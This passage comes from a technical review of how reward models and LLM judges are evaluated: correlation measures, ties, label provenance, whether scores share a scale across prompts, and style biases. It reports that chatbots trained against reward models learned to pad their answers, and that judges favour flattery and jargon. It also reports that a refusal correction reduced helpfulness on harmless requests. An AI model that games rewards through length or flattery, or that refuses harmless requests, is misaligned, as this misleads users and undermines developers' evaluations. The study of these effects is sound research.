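pooled r = √(Bₛ × Bₕ) × r between prompts + √(Wₛ × Wₕ) × r within prompts

Landesberg (2026) measured both parts for an LLM judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers: two from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and Landesberg compared its ratings with reference labels already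 in the dataset.

The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or 0.06, to the pooled correlation. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall.

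With the between-prompt part fixed at 0.41, a judge that couldn't tell answers to the same prompt apart would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, while one that judged them perfectly would reach only 0.63. Someone who saw only the pooled correlations might think the second judge was just slightly better than the first.

Landesberg then used the judge to pick the best of the four answers to each prompt, choosing at random if several shared the top rating. The measure of success was recovery:

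recovery = (value of the judge's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

The judge recovered 21.0% of the gap in average label between a random choice and the best choice, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the answer with the highest label 31.6% of the time. If four answers had labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice would average 0.74, and recovering 21% of the gap to 0.90 would raise that to about 0.78.

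If scores and labels follow bell curves without ties, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so it would be 27% here. Landesberg attributes the shortfall from 27% mainly to ties. The study also compared five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
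| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and it ranks Claude Sonnet 4 above GPT-4.1-mini, while the within-prompt correlation ranks it below. The pooled correlation can also rise without improving selection. When Landesberg rescaled the judges' ratings to match the labels better, without changing their order, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average but recovery barely changed.

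Very bad answers inflate the numbers even more because they widen the range of quality, the reverse of range restriction. The dataset also had a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four answers.

A pooled correlation is still useful for comparing whole chatbots, because errors on single answers tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a cheap judge scored answers from five systems, and its unadjusted averages ranked 90.9% of the pairs of systems correctly. However, four of the ten pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful system.

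We can't assume these splits apply to Jiang and colleagues' reward models. When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, its mean score for each prompt may be partly arbitrary, which could make the pooled correlation lower than the within-prompt one. Someone would have to calculate the within-prompt correlation from the 15 answers to each prompt.

### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge in Landesberg's main test used only about 20 different ratings, and it gave tied ratings to 66.5% of the pairs of serious answers to the same prompt. When the ratings differed, the judge agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right reduces this to 55.2%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

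The judge's ratings were concentrated on a few steps of the scale. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found that 61% of the judge's ratings were exactly 0.85 out of 1 in a public sample of what appear to be the same data. The number of steps was a smaller problem. In a simulation by Landesberg, replacing a continuous scale with 20 steps lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

One possible remedy is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, but the improvement wasn't limited to those pairs. On 3,662 pairs that had the same rating but different labels, the judge nearly always picked a winner when shown both answers and was right 78.5% of the time.

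The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate ratings and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with separate ratings and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used about twice as much text. These samples are small, but pairwise judging did not help in either one.

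Some ties may also be correct. In Sood's sample, the judge tied 12 of 14 pairs in which both answers came from the same model with the same instructions, but only 2 of 20 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Sood argues that a judge is more useful for comparing answers than for measuring them, partly because it was right on 22 of the 26 same-prompt pairs it didn't tie. But 18 of those 26 included an unhelpful answer, and the judge got only 4 of the other 8 right.

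### Where the reference labels came from

None of these results directly measures how well the judge's scores track human ratings, because the labels probably didn't come from people. Landesberg uses the labels as released, without tracing their origin. The set-up closely matches the one in Landesberg and Narayan's paper, which has the same five sources of answers and about 5,000 prompts from the same website. The labels in that paper were quality scores from GPT-5, and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. Sood says the public sample also uses GPT-5 for the labels and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. If these labels did come from GPT-5, the pooled correlation of 0.47 measures agreement between two language models.

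The identity of the judge in the main test is also in some doubt. Landesberg names GPT-5, but GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain in the 40-prompt test, far more than the 21.0% recovered in the main test. GPT-4.1-nano seems a better match. In a separate comparison with labels from GPT-5.2, its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, close to the main results.

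If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate ratings and GPT-5 made the pairwise comparisons, the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% would be partly due to GPT-5 being a stronger judge and having written the labels itself. GPT-5.2's lead over the other judges may also be partly due to its similarity to GPT-5.

The labels are also noisy, because Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each answer once, with some randomness in its output. If four answers were equally good, the highest label would still exceed the average by about one standard deviation of the noise, and this would enter the recovery calculation as a gain that the judge had missed. Noise that varies from answer to answer also lowers the within-prompt ceiling more than the pooled one. If it made up a third of the within-prompt variance in the labels, the within-prompt ceiling would be 0.82 and the pooled ceiling 0.97.

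The same calculation separates agreement about prompts from agreement about answers whoever supplied the labels, but the values may differ for human ratings. In a smaller check, Landesberg used 300 prompts from the human-rated HelpSteer2 dataset, with two answers to each. The within-prompt correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 49.5%. If the judge's scores were compared with the human ratings, an LLM judge can track people's views of answers to the same prompt much better than 0.27 implies.

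### Reporting a correlation

A sound report of a correlation between scores and ratings should include:

- **The source of the ratings**, meaning who or what gave them, the instructions, and how many ratings each answer received.
- **The type of correlation**, both pooled and within prompts, with the share of the variance in scores and ratings that lies between prompts.
- **The noise ceiling** for each of these correlations, and how well one person's ratings predict the average of the others.
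- **The spread of the average ratings** in the full set and in every subset, so that readers can work out how far a correlation would fall from range restriction alone.
- **The number of prompts and answers**, with an interval calculated by resampling whole prompts.
- **The share of ties**, separately for scores and ratings, and how the analysis treats them.
- **The gaps between scores for answers that people like equally**, on the model's original scale, if the report claims that the model treats such answers unequally.

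## Whether scores can be compared across prompts

Some uses of a reward model need scores to be on a common scale across prompts. A developer who keeps the top 30% of a large collection of answers has to decide whether a metaphor with a score of 1.5 is better than a product description with a score of 1.2. Setting a single threshold for acceptable answers to every prompt also requires a common scale. Llama 2's developers assumed a common scale when they proposed the score as a measure of single answers, but pairwise training doesn't guarantee one.

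### The constant that pairwise training leaves free

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. Now add a constant c(x), which can differ between prompts but is the same for every answer to one prompt. The gap between answers A and B becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, pairwise accuracy or best-of-n selection, because the constant cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. It also cancels in GRPO, which uses only differences from the prompt's mean score. The constant can therefore differ between prompts, for example 0 for one and 1,000 for another.

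If a filter ranks responses across prompts, adding a constant to every score for one prompt can change which responses it keeps. Suppose two metaphors score 2.0 and 1.0, and two emails score 1.5 and 0.5. Keeping the top half selects the better metaphor and the better email. Adding 2 to both email scores leaves the emails in the same order, but the same rule now keeps both emails and neither metaphor.

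Training on ratings removes this freedom. Let e be an answer's score minus its rating, and let ē be the mean of e over the answers to one prompt. The average squared error for that prompt then has two parts:

mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + ē²

The first part measures errors in the differences between answers, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it. The second part is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. If two answers have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 3 and 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. Adding 1 to both scores reduces the loss to 0 but wouldn't change a Bradley-Terry loss.

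### Keeping the best 30% of answers

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the part of the score that pairwise training does not constrain is useful in practice. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four answers to each prompt and a human rating of each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used each scorer to select 454 of the 1,512 answers (30%) and calculated their mean rating. Random selection would give a mean of 2.83, and selecting the highest-rated answers would give 3.73.

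The researchers then removed the prompt-level part of the scores and selected again. Two small chatbots each wrote six more answers to every prompt, and the researchers subtracted the mean score of these 12 answers from the score of each of the original four. This doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, so any change in the selection comes from comparisons between prompts.

| Scorer | Type | Mean rating of selected answers | Change after subtracting prompt means | Selected answers replaced |
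|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | trained on pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | trained on pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | trained on pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | trained on ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM, 8B | trained on ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA, 7B | trained on ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LLM judge | 3.23 | −0.10 | not given |
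| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM judge | 3.26 | −0.22 | not given |

Selecting answers by the six reward models' original scores achieved 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection. Subtracting each prompt's mean score made the selection worse for every scorer. With Skywork-Reward-V2, it changed half of the selected answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, so the average rating of the whole selection fell by 0.33. For the six reward models, the selection was worse at every cut-off from 10% to 70%.

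The size of the loss depends on where the extra answers come from. When the researchers used six answers from a third small chatbot, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, and DPA's was too small to distinguish from zero. They also tried reducing or otherwise changing the weight given to the prompt means, and found no clear improvement over the unadjusted scores.

Two further tests used other measures of quality. On 500 news articles with eight summaries each, subtracting the prompt means left less key content in the selected summaries for five of the six reward models, though one of those drops could be chance. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, subtracting the means made the selected answers follow the instructions 6 to 11 percentage points less often. All six answers passed on 218 of these prompts and all six failed on 54, so a scorer that recognises easy prompts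 has a large advantage.

That advantage has a drawback when filtering training data, because such a filter favours prompts that chatbots already answer well and may discard the ones they most need training on. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained chatbots on data filtered with and without the prompt means, and two LLM judges preferred neither version, so the higher ratings of the selected answers haven't yet led to a better chatbot.

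### Why pair-trained scores contain information about prompts

The pair-trained models lost 0.25 points on average and the rating-trained ones 0.11. This is surprising, because the pairwise loss doesn't depend on a prompt's mean score. Yet for the two Skywork models, a predictor based only on prompt-level information, which couldn't distinguish between answers to the same prompt, selected answers with average ratings of 3.05 and 3.15. A predictor based only on how each answer's score compared with its prompt's mean did worse, at 2.94 and 2.95.

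The likely explanation is that the same weights compute the scores for all prompts, so the network does not set each prompt's constant independently, even though the constant does not affect the loss. If training lowers the scores of answers that ignore part of the request, it does so for every prompt. When all four answers to a difficult prompt ignore part of the request, all four get low scores, and the prompt's mean score is low even if nobody has compared answers to different prompts.

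One of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments fits this explanation. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 for the six reward models. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same vague instruction, such as "Please respond", and scored the answers again, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The correlation therefore seems to depend on scoring an answer together with its request, and not just on how well written the answer is. Some of the fall may be due to the odd input, since reward models are rarely given long, detailed answers to "Please respond".

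Some prompts also tend to get higher-rated answers than others, and reward model scores partly reflect this. The researchers split each prompt's four answers into two pairs and correlated the model's mean score for one pair with the mean human rating of the other. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31, compared with 0.38 when they used human ratings for both pairs. So a reward model's scores for two answers predict how people will rate two other answers to the same prompt nearly as well as human ratings do.

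### Scores vary more between prompts than ratings do

The prompt-level part of the score is useful but often far too large. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores, and for 46% and 50% in the two Claude judges' scores. They account for essentially none of the variance in the human ratings (the estimate is −1%, which sampling error can produce when the true value is near zero).

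Prompt length is one source of the excess. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. People rated the answers to both halves about equally, but all 17 scorers tested rated answers to the longer prompts lower, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. A filter based on these scores would discard too many answers to long prompts.

Subtracting the prompt means gave mixed results on HelpSteer2, even though they seem to be mostly noise there. The Spearman correlation with ratings rose by 0.01 to 0.03 for four of the six reward models, but the mean rating of the top 30% fell for all six, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. On HelpSteer, the correlation fell for all six, by 0.08 to 0.15. The HelpSteer2 test is rougher because there are only two answers per prompt, so the researchers had to estimate each prompt's mean from the same answers they were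 ranking.

The human figure for HelpSteer2 may also be misleadingly low. Its annotators saw both answers to a prompt together and rated each one. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 may mark the other down to show that it is worse, even if both are better than most answers to other prompts. This would hide real differences between prompts, and it is consistent with the slightly negative correlation (−0.08) between the two ratings for a prompt. In HelpSteer, where the ratings were independent, prompts account for 26% of the variance in ratings, compared with 45% to 65% for 18 scorers.

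HelpSteer has a different weakness in that only one person rated each answer. The noise in single ratings counts as variation within prompts, so the share of variation between prompts looks smaller than it is. Correcting for this raises that share from 26% to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable a single rating is, which the researchers had to take from HelpSteer2. At 55%, people's ratings would vary between prompts about as much as many models' scores do.

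Having a single rater also makes the best possible result of 3.73 unrealistic. Picking the answers with the highest ratings means picking those that happened to get a generous rater, which no scorer can predict. The losses from subtracting prompt means are more trustworthy, because they are differences between averages over 454 answers, where generous and harsh raters should largely balance out. A bigger concern is that the training data of ArmoRM and DPA, which had the two highest results, included HelpSteer. The gap between them and the pair-trained models may therefore have little to do with training on ratings rather than pairs.

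A fixed threshold worked better than these differences suggest. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. The increase may reflect more good answers in HelpSteer2 rather than a shift in the scoring scale, because the answers kept there had average ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, about the same as in HelpSteer. However, 3% to 9% of the answers kept from HelpSteer2 had a rating below 2, compared with 3% or less in the original half.

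### Training on ratings instead of pairs

Comparing released models can't settle whether training on ratings gives a better common scale, because the models differ in many other ways. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore trained small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, using the two-part loss described earlier. One version kept both parts. Another matched each prompt's mean score to the mean rating of a different prompt. A third dropped the part about means, which left the constant as free as it is in pairwise training. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

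| Training target for each prompt's mean score | Selected answers, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Selected answers, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own mean rating | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The version with no target for the mean was the most accurate within prompts at both sizes, but it selected worse answers than the version with the correct target. The gap was 0.12 points for the larger model and 0.10 for the smaller one, and the version with the correct target did better in all five runs at each size. Choosing between these models by pairwise accuracy would therefore lead to the wrong choice for filtering. Because their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, the result mainly shows that accuracy can entirely miss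 a gain in selection, rather than that good ranking harms selection.

The researchers also trained models of the same sizes on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, which allowed a direct comparison of a loss on ratings with the Bradley-Terry loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the HelpSteer answers selected across prompts had an average rating of 3.22 with the rating-trained model and 3.04 with the pair-trained one. When the models picked the best of four answers to each prompt, the difference was only 0.02 points and could be due to chance. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more for comparisons across prompts than within them, as the algebra predicts. Here the version with the correct means was also the most accurate of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, so the reversal in the table isn't a general rule.

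Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for HelpSteer2-Preference, and found almost no difference on RewardBench between models trained on ratings and models trained on pairs. This is compatible with the earlier result, because RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt and so can't show whether a model's scores share a scale across prompts. Wang and colleagues still recommended rating-trained models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, because those models' scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale. They thought pair-trained scores could only rank answers to the same prompt.

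Their own best model, trained on ratings and then on pairs, illustrates how a scale can get lost. The second stage used this loss:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is the strength of the annotators' preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones, but the scores still affect the loss only through the gap between them. Finally, they moved the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had taken them, which raised its RewardBench result from 93.7% to 94.1%. The first stage had trained the model to score on a scale from 0 to 4, but by the end its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

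When the order was reversed, a model trained on pairs first and then on ratings reached 92.2%, below the 93.0% from ratings alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that pair-trained scores as low as −35 cause very large squared errors when training on ratings begins. Nobody has reported how well models trained on both select answers across prompts, so we don't know how much of the benefit of ratings remains after the second stage.

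The advice to compare scores from pair-trained models only within a prompt now looks too strict. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the pair-trained Skywork-Reward-V2 selected answers almost as well as the rating-trained URM did. The advice was based partly on RewardBench results, in which an answer scoring about −15 was as likely to be the rejected one as the chosen one. This overlap doesn't prove that the scale is meaningless, because the rejected answer to an easy prompt can be better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

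A much smaller rating-trained model has been used with some success to train chatbots. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters. The team trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, after converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. PrefBERT reads a reference answer and the answer to be scored, but not the prompt, so its scores reflect how good an answer is relative to that reference.

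The team used PrefBERT to train a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with GRPO, and trained a second copy with a pair-trained reward model 20 times PrefBERT's size. GPT-4 rated the two chatbots' answers almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5. Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They gave PrefBERT's chatbot an average of 3.36 and the other one 2.55. The second chatbot had learned to write very long answers, averaging 710 words against 258. (The 3.36 is lower than the averages of 3.5 to 3.6 reported for each of the three groups of prompts, so one of these figures must be wrong, but the gap is wide either way.)

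This result provides little evidence about common scales, because GRPO works without one. The two reward models also differed in size, training data and access to a reference answer. A better explanation for PrefBERT's advantage is that it resists rewarding length alone, perhaps because it uses the reference.

### Learning from users' reactions

Ratings are expensive, but chatbot users give opinions for free when they thank a chatbot or complain about a mistake. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used such reactions to train a reward model without any paired comparisons. They took real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and had a language model sort users' follow-up messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, no clear reaction, engagement with the answer, and explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% expressed no opinion,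 17% were negative and only 1% were positive, so the team counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. Dropping the unclear cases left 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4.

A squared-error loss would assume that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction. Peng and colleagues avoided this with ordinal regression, which trains the model to estimate three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

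score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the model's expected label. Adding a constant to a prompt's scores would make these predictions wrong, so training on labels puts scores from different prompts on a common scale, just as training on ratings does.

The team tested the scale on 948 new answers, each with a positive or negative user reaction. They measured how often an answer with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, whatever their prompts. WildReward did considerably better than reward models trained on pairs. However, the same procedure produced the labels for training and testing, and the other models weren't trained to predict users' reactions. As with a pooled correlation, a model could also do well just by giving lower scores to answers to the kinds of prompt that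 draw the most complaints.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that the advantage of a common scale for users' reactions doesn't carry over to helpfulness ratings. In their test on HelpSteer, WildReward's 8-billion-parameter version selected answers with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models and slightly below Skywork-Reward-V2. That average fell by 0.17 points when they subtracted the prompt means, which is also typical.

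User reactions can also be misleading for whole groups of prompts. Some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, a tiny part of the data. Their 4-billion-parameter model preferred a justified refusal 28.5% of the time without the correction and 90.4% with it. However, the correction also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

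### Comparing answers to different prompts

Another possible remedy is to allow pairwise choices between answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula does not require both answers to share a prompt once a network predicts scores from features of the prompt and answer. They see no inherent advantage in that restriction and argue that comparisons across prompts can improve reward models.

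Such comparisons would also help to fix the scale. If answer A responds to prompt 1 and answer B to prompt 2, adding constants changes the gap to

r(1, A) − r(2, B) + c(1) − c(2)

The constants no longer cancel unless they are equal. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, the scores are fixed except that the same number can be added to all of them, which doesn't affect a filter that keeps the top 30%. In principle, 9,999 well-chosen comparisons could link 10,000 prompts in a chain. But a single choice is a noisy measure of the gap between two answers, and the errors would build up along the chain, so a reliable scale would need many more links or a reward model that generalises well from the existing ones.

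The harder problem is what to ask the raters. A choice between a metaphor about time and a refund email is less clear than a choice between two such metaphors. Some raters may pick the text they would rather read, and the scores would then reflect the popularity of the request. Sun and colleagues' basic model assumes that raters' private biases follow the same distribution for every prompt. This assumption is less plausible when one rater dislikes all poetry and another finds all business emails dull. The instructions could ask which answer comes closer to what its own user wanted, but a rater would first have to judge each answer against its own prompt, which takes most of the effort of rating it.

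## What the score responds to: helpfulness, safety and style

A score can track people's ratings for the wrong reasons. If people like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model that only counted words would still correlate with average ratings. The correlation would break down once a chatbot learned to pad its answers. How far we can trust a score therefore depends on whether the features that raise it also raise people's ratings.

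### Several qualities in one number

Suppose a score is 0.7 times an answer's correctness plus 0.3 times its wordiness. A short answer with 4 for correctness and 1 for wordiness scores 3.1, and a long one with 3 for correctness and 4 for wordiness scores 3.3. Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell that the long answer scored higher only because it was wordier.

Some models make the parts visible. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a model trained on these ratings can have one output for each. ArmoRM has 19 outputs. As *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains, its developers took a reward model already trained on pairs, froze it, and fitted only a final linear layer to predict the ratings. A second small network sets the weight of each output according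 to the prompt:

score = w₁(prompt) × output₁ + … + w₁₉(prompt) × output₁₉

Users can also read a single output instead of the total. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used only the helpfulness outputs of ArmoRM, URM and DPA in their main tests. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines pairs of ArmoRM's outputs, such as honesty and verbosity, to create training preferences whose components are known.

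The two designs also differ inside the network. *reward-lens* (2026) traces how the gap between two answers' scores builds up from layer to layer. In a single-score Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality the pair tested. In ArmoRM, the halfway point usually came earlier and varied much more from pair to pair. These measurements locate a preference in the network but don't identify the feature of the answer that caused it.

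### Longer answers, higher scores

Length was the first style feature that researchers studied closely. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter chatbots against reward models for three kinds of data: general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack Exchange), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). Answers got longer in all three, and on WebGPT their average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

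The team measured how much of the rise in scores came from length by sorting answers by length into 20-token groups and comparing scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, scores rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The gain among answers of similar length was 2% of the overall gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is rough, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a gentler training run with more overlap in length, the share was 15%.

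The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. LLM judges, used in place of people, preferred the resulting WebGPT chatbot to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained with the reward model. Results were equally close on the other two datasets. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT chatbot won only 48% of the time, so the judges weren't simply favoring longer answers. Training for length seems to have improved the answers in other ways too.

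The training pairs leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward models' scores leaned heavily.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, within prompts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths in the training pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
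| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation and nearly all of the accuracy, so this reward model had learned little besides length. Some of the loss may be because balancing also discards training data. On RLCD, the correlation remained. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in how the models learned. The models learned almost nothing from most pairs, and the few on which they became confident were mostly pairs where the longer answer won. When they were confidently wrong, it was mostly on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer.

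### Correlation and controlled edits

To measure how one feature, such as length, affects the score, we need pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. A correlation between score and length isn't enough, because longer answers may also have better explanations and fewer typos, and the score may respond to those.

Language models can write such pairs, but they tend to change other things as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening letter and nothing else. GPT-4o fixed the typos too. One review scored −7.6 in its original form and −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points.

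Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. They had GPT-4o turn the rewritten review back into one that began with a vowel, which gave a version with a vowel and no typos. It also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, an effect of zero, because GPT-4o had cleaned up both. The estimate for a feature is the average of such differences over many texts:

effect = mean of (score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it)

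This works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and add the same amount to the score with or without the feature.

When the team applied the method to leading reward models of 2024, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. This is compatible with the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues saw, because their reward models were older and trained on less data, and a chatbot can raise its score with longer answers if the extra words add something else that the model scores highly. The measured effect of length also depends on the rewriting instruction, because an answer can grow through padding or through new information, and people value these differently.

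### Good style against correct content

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses edited answers to test whether reward models favour style over correctness. It contains a right answer and a wrong one for each of 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Most of the answers came from GPT-4o, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising which one came from the better chatbot. In the chat category, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and annotators checked that the errors were there.

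GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. A scorer based only on style, favoring the more elaborate answer, would get 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, while a scorer based only on content would do equally well on all three.

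| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM, 8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Most models in the team's top 20 tended to give elaborate answers higher scores. SOLAR, a chatbot whose own word probabilities served as scores, tended to score simpler answers higher. On hard comparisons in mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was right only 28.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

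Scores on RM-Bench have since risen a great deal, though *AdaJudge* (2026) still describes it as a test of robustness to style. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 2025 averages 92.8%. This is the mean of its accuracies on easy, normal and hard comparisons, so its hard accuracy must be at least 78%, even if it scored perfectly on the other two.

RM-Bench shows that the edits change the scores, but they change the amount of information as well as the style. In the chat category, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the short versions must leave out a lot. The team also had people check whether the answers were correct, but didn't ask which they preferred. A reader who missed the factual error might well have chosen the longer answer too. The reward model's score would then match the average human rating even though it favored the incorrect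 answer.

Liu and colleagues also used these answers to test whether separate outputs measure separate things. Nemotron's correctness output should depend only on whether an answer is right, and its verbosity output only on the answer's length. The correctness output separated right answers from wrong ones in the safety category, but its scores for the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. A label such as "correctness" therefore identifies the ratings an output was trained to predict, but does not mean that the output can detect errors.

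### Biases people share and biases the model adds

If people also like lists, a higher score for lists isn't an error in predicting their average rating, though a developer may still want to discourage it. To check whether people favour the same features that a reward model scores higher, researchers have to show them the same edited pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the double-rewrite method to make 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. They tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges.

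The reward models scored the version with a list higher about as often as people chose it, and their scores differed from the human majority's choice on only about 15% of pairs. They scored versions with jargon or vague wording higher far more often than people chose them, and their scores differed from the majority's choice on more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models scored it higher slightly less often than people chose it.

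Reward models and people can favor a trait at similar overall rates but disagree about individual answers. On flattery, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Since people chose the flattering version about half the time, a scorer that guessed at random would have disagreed on about 50%.

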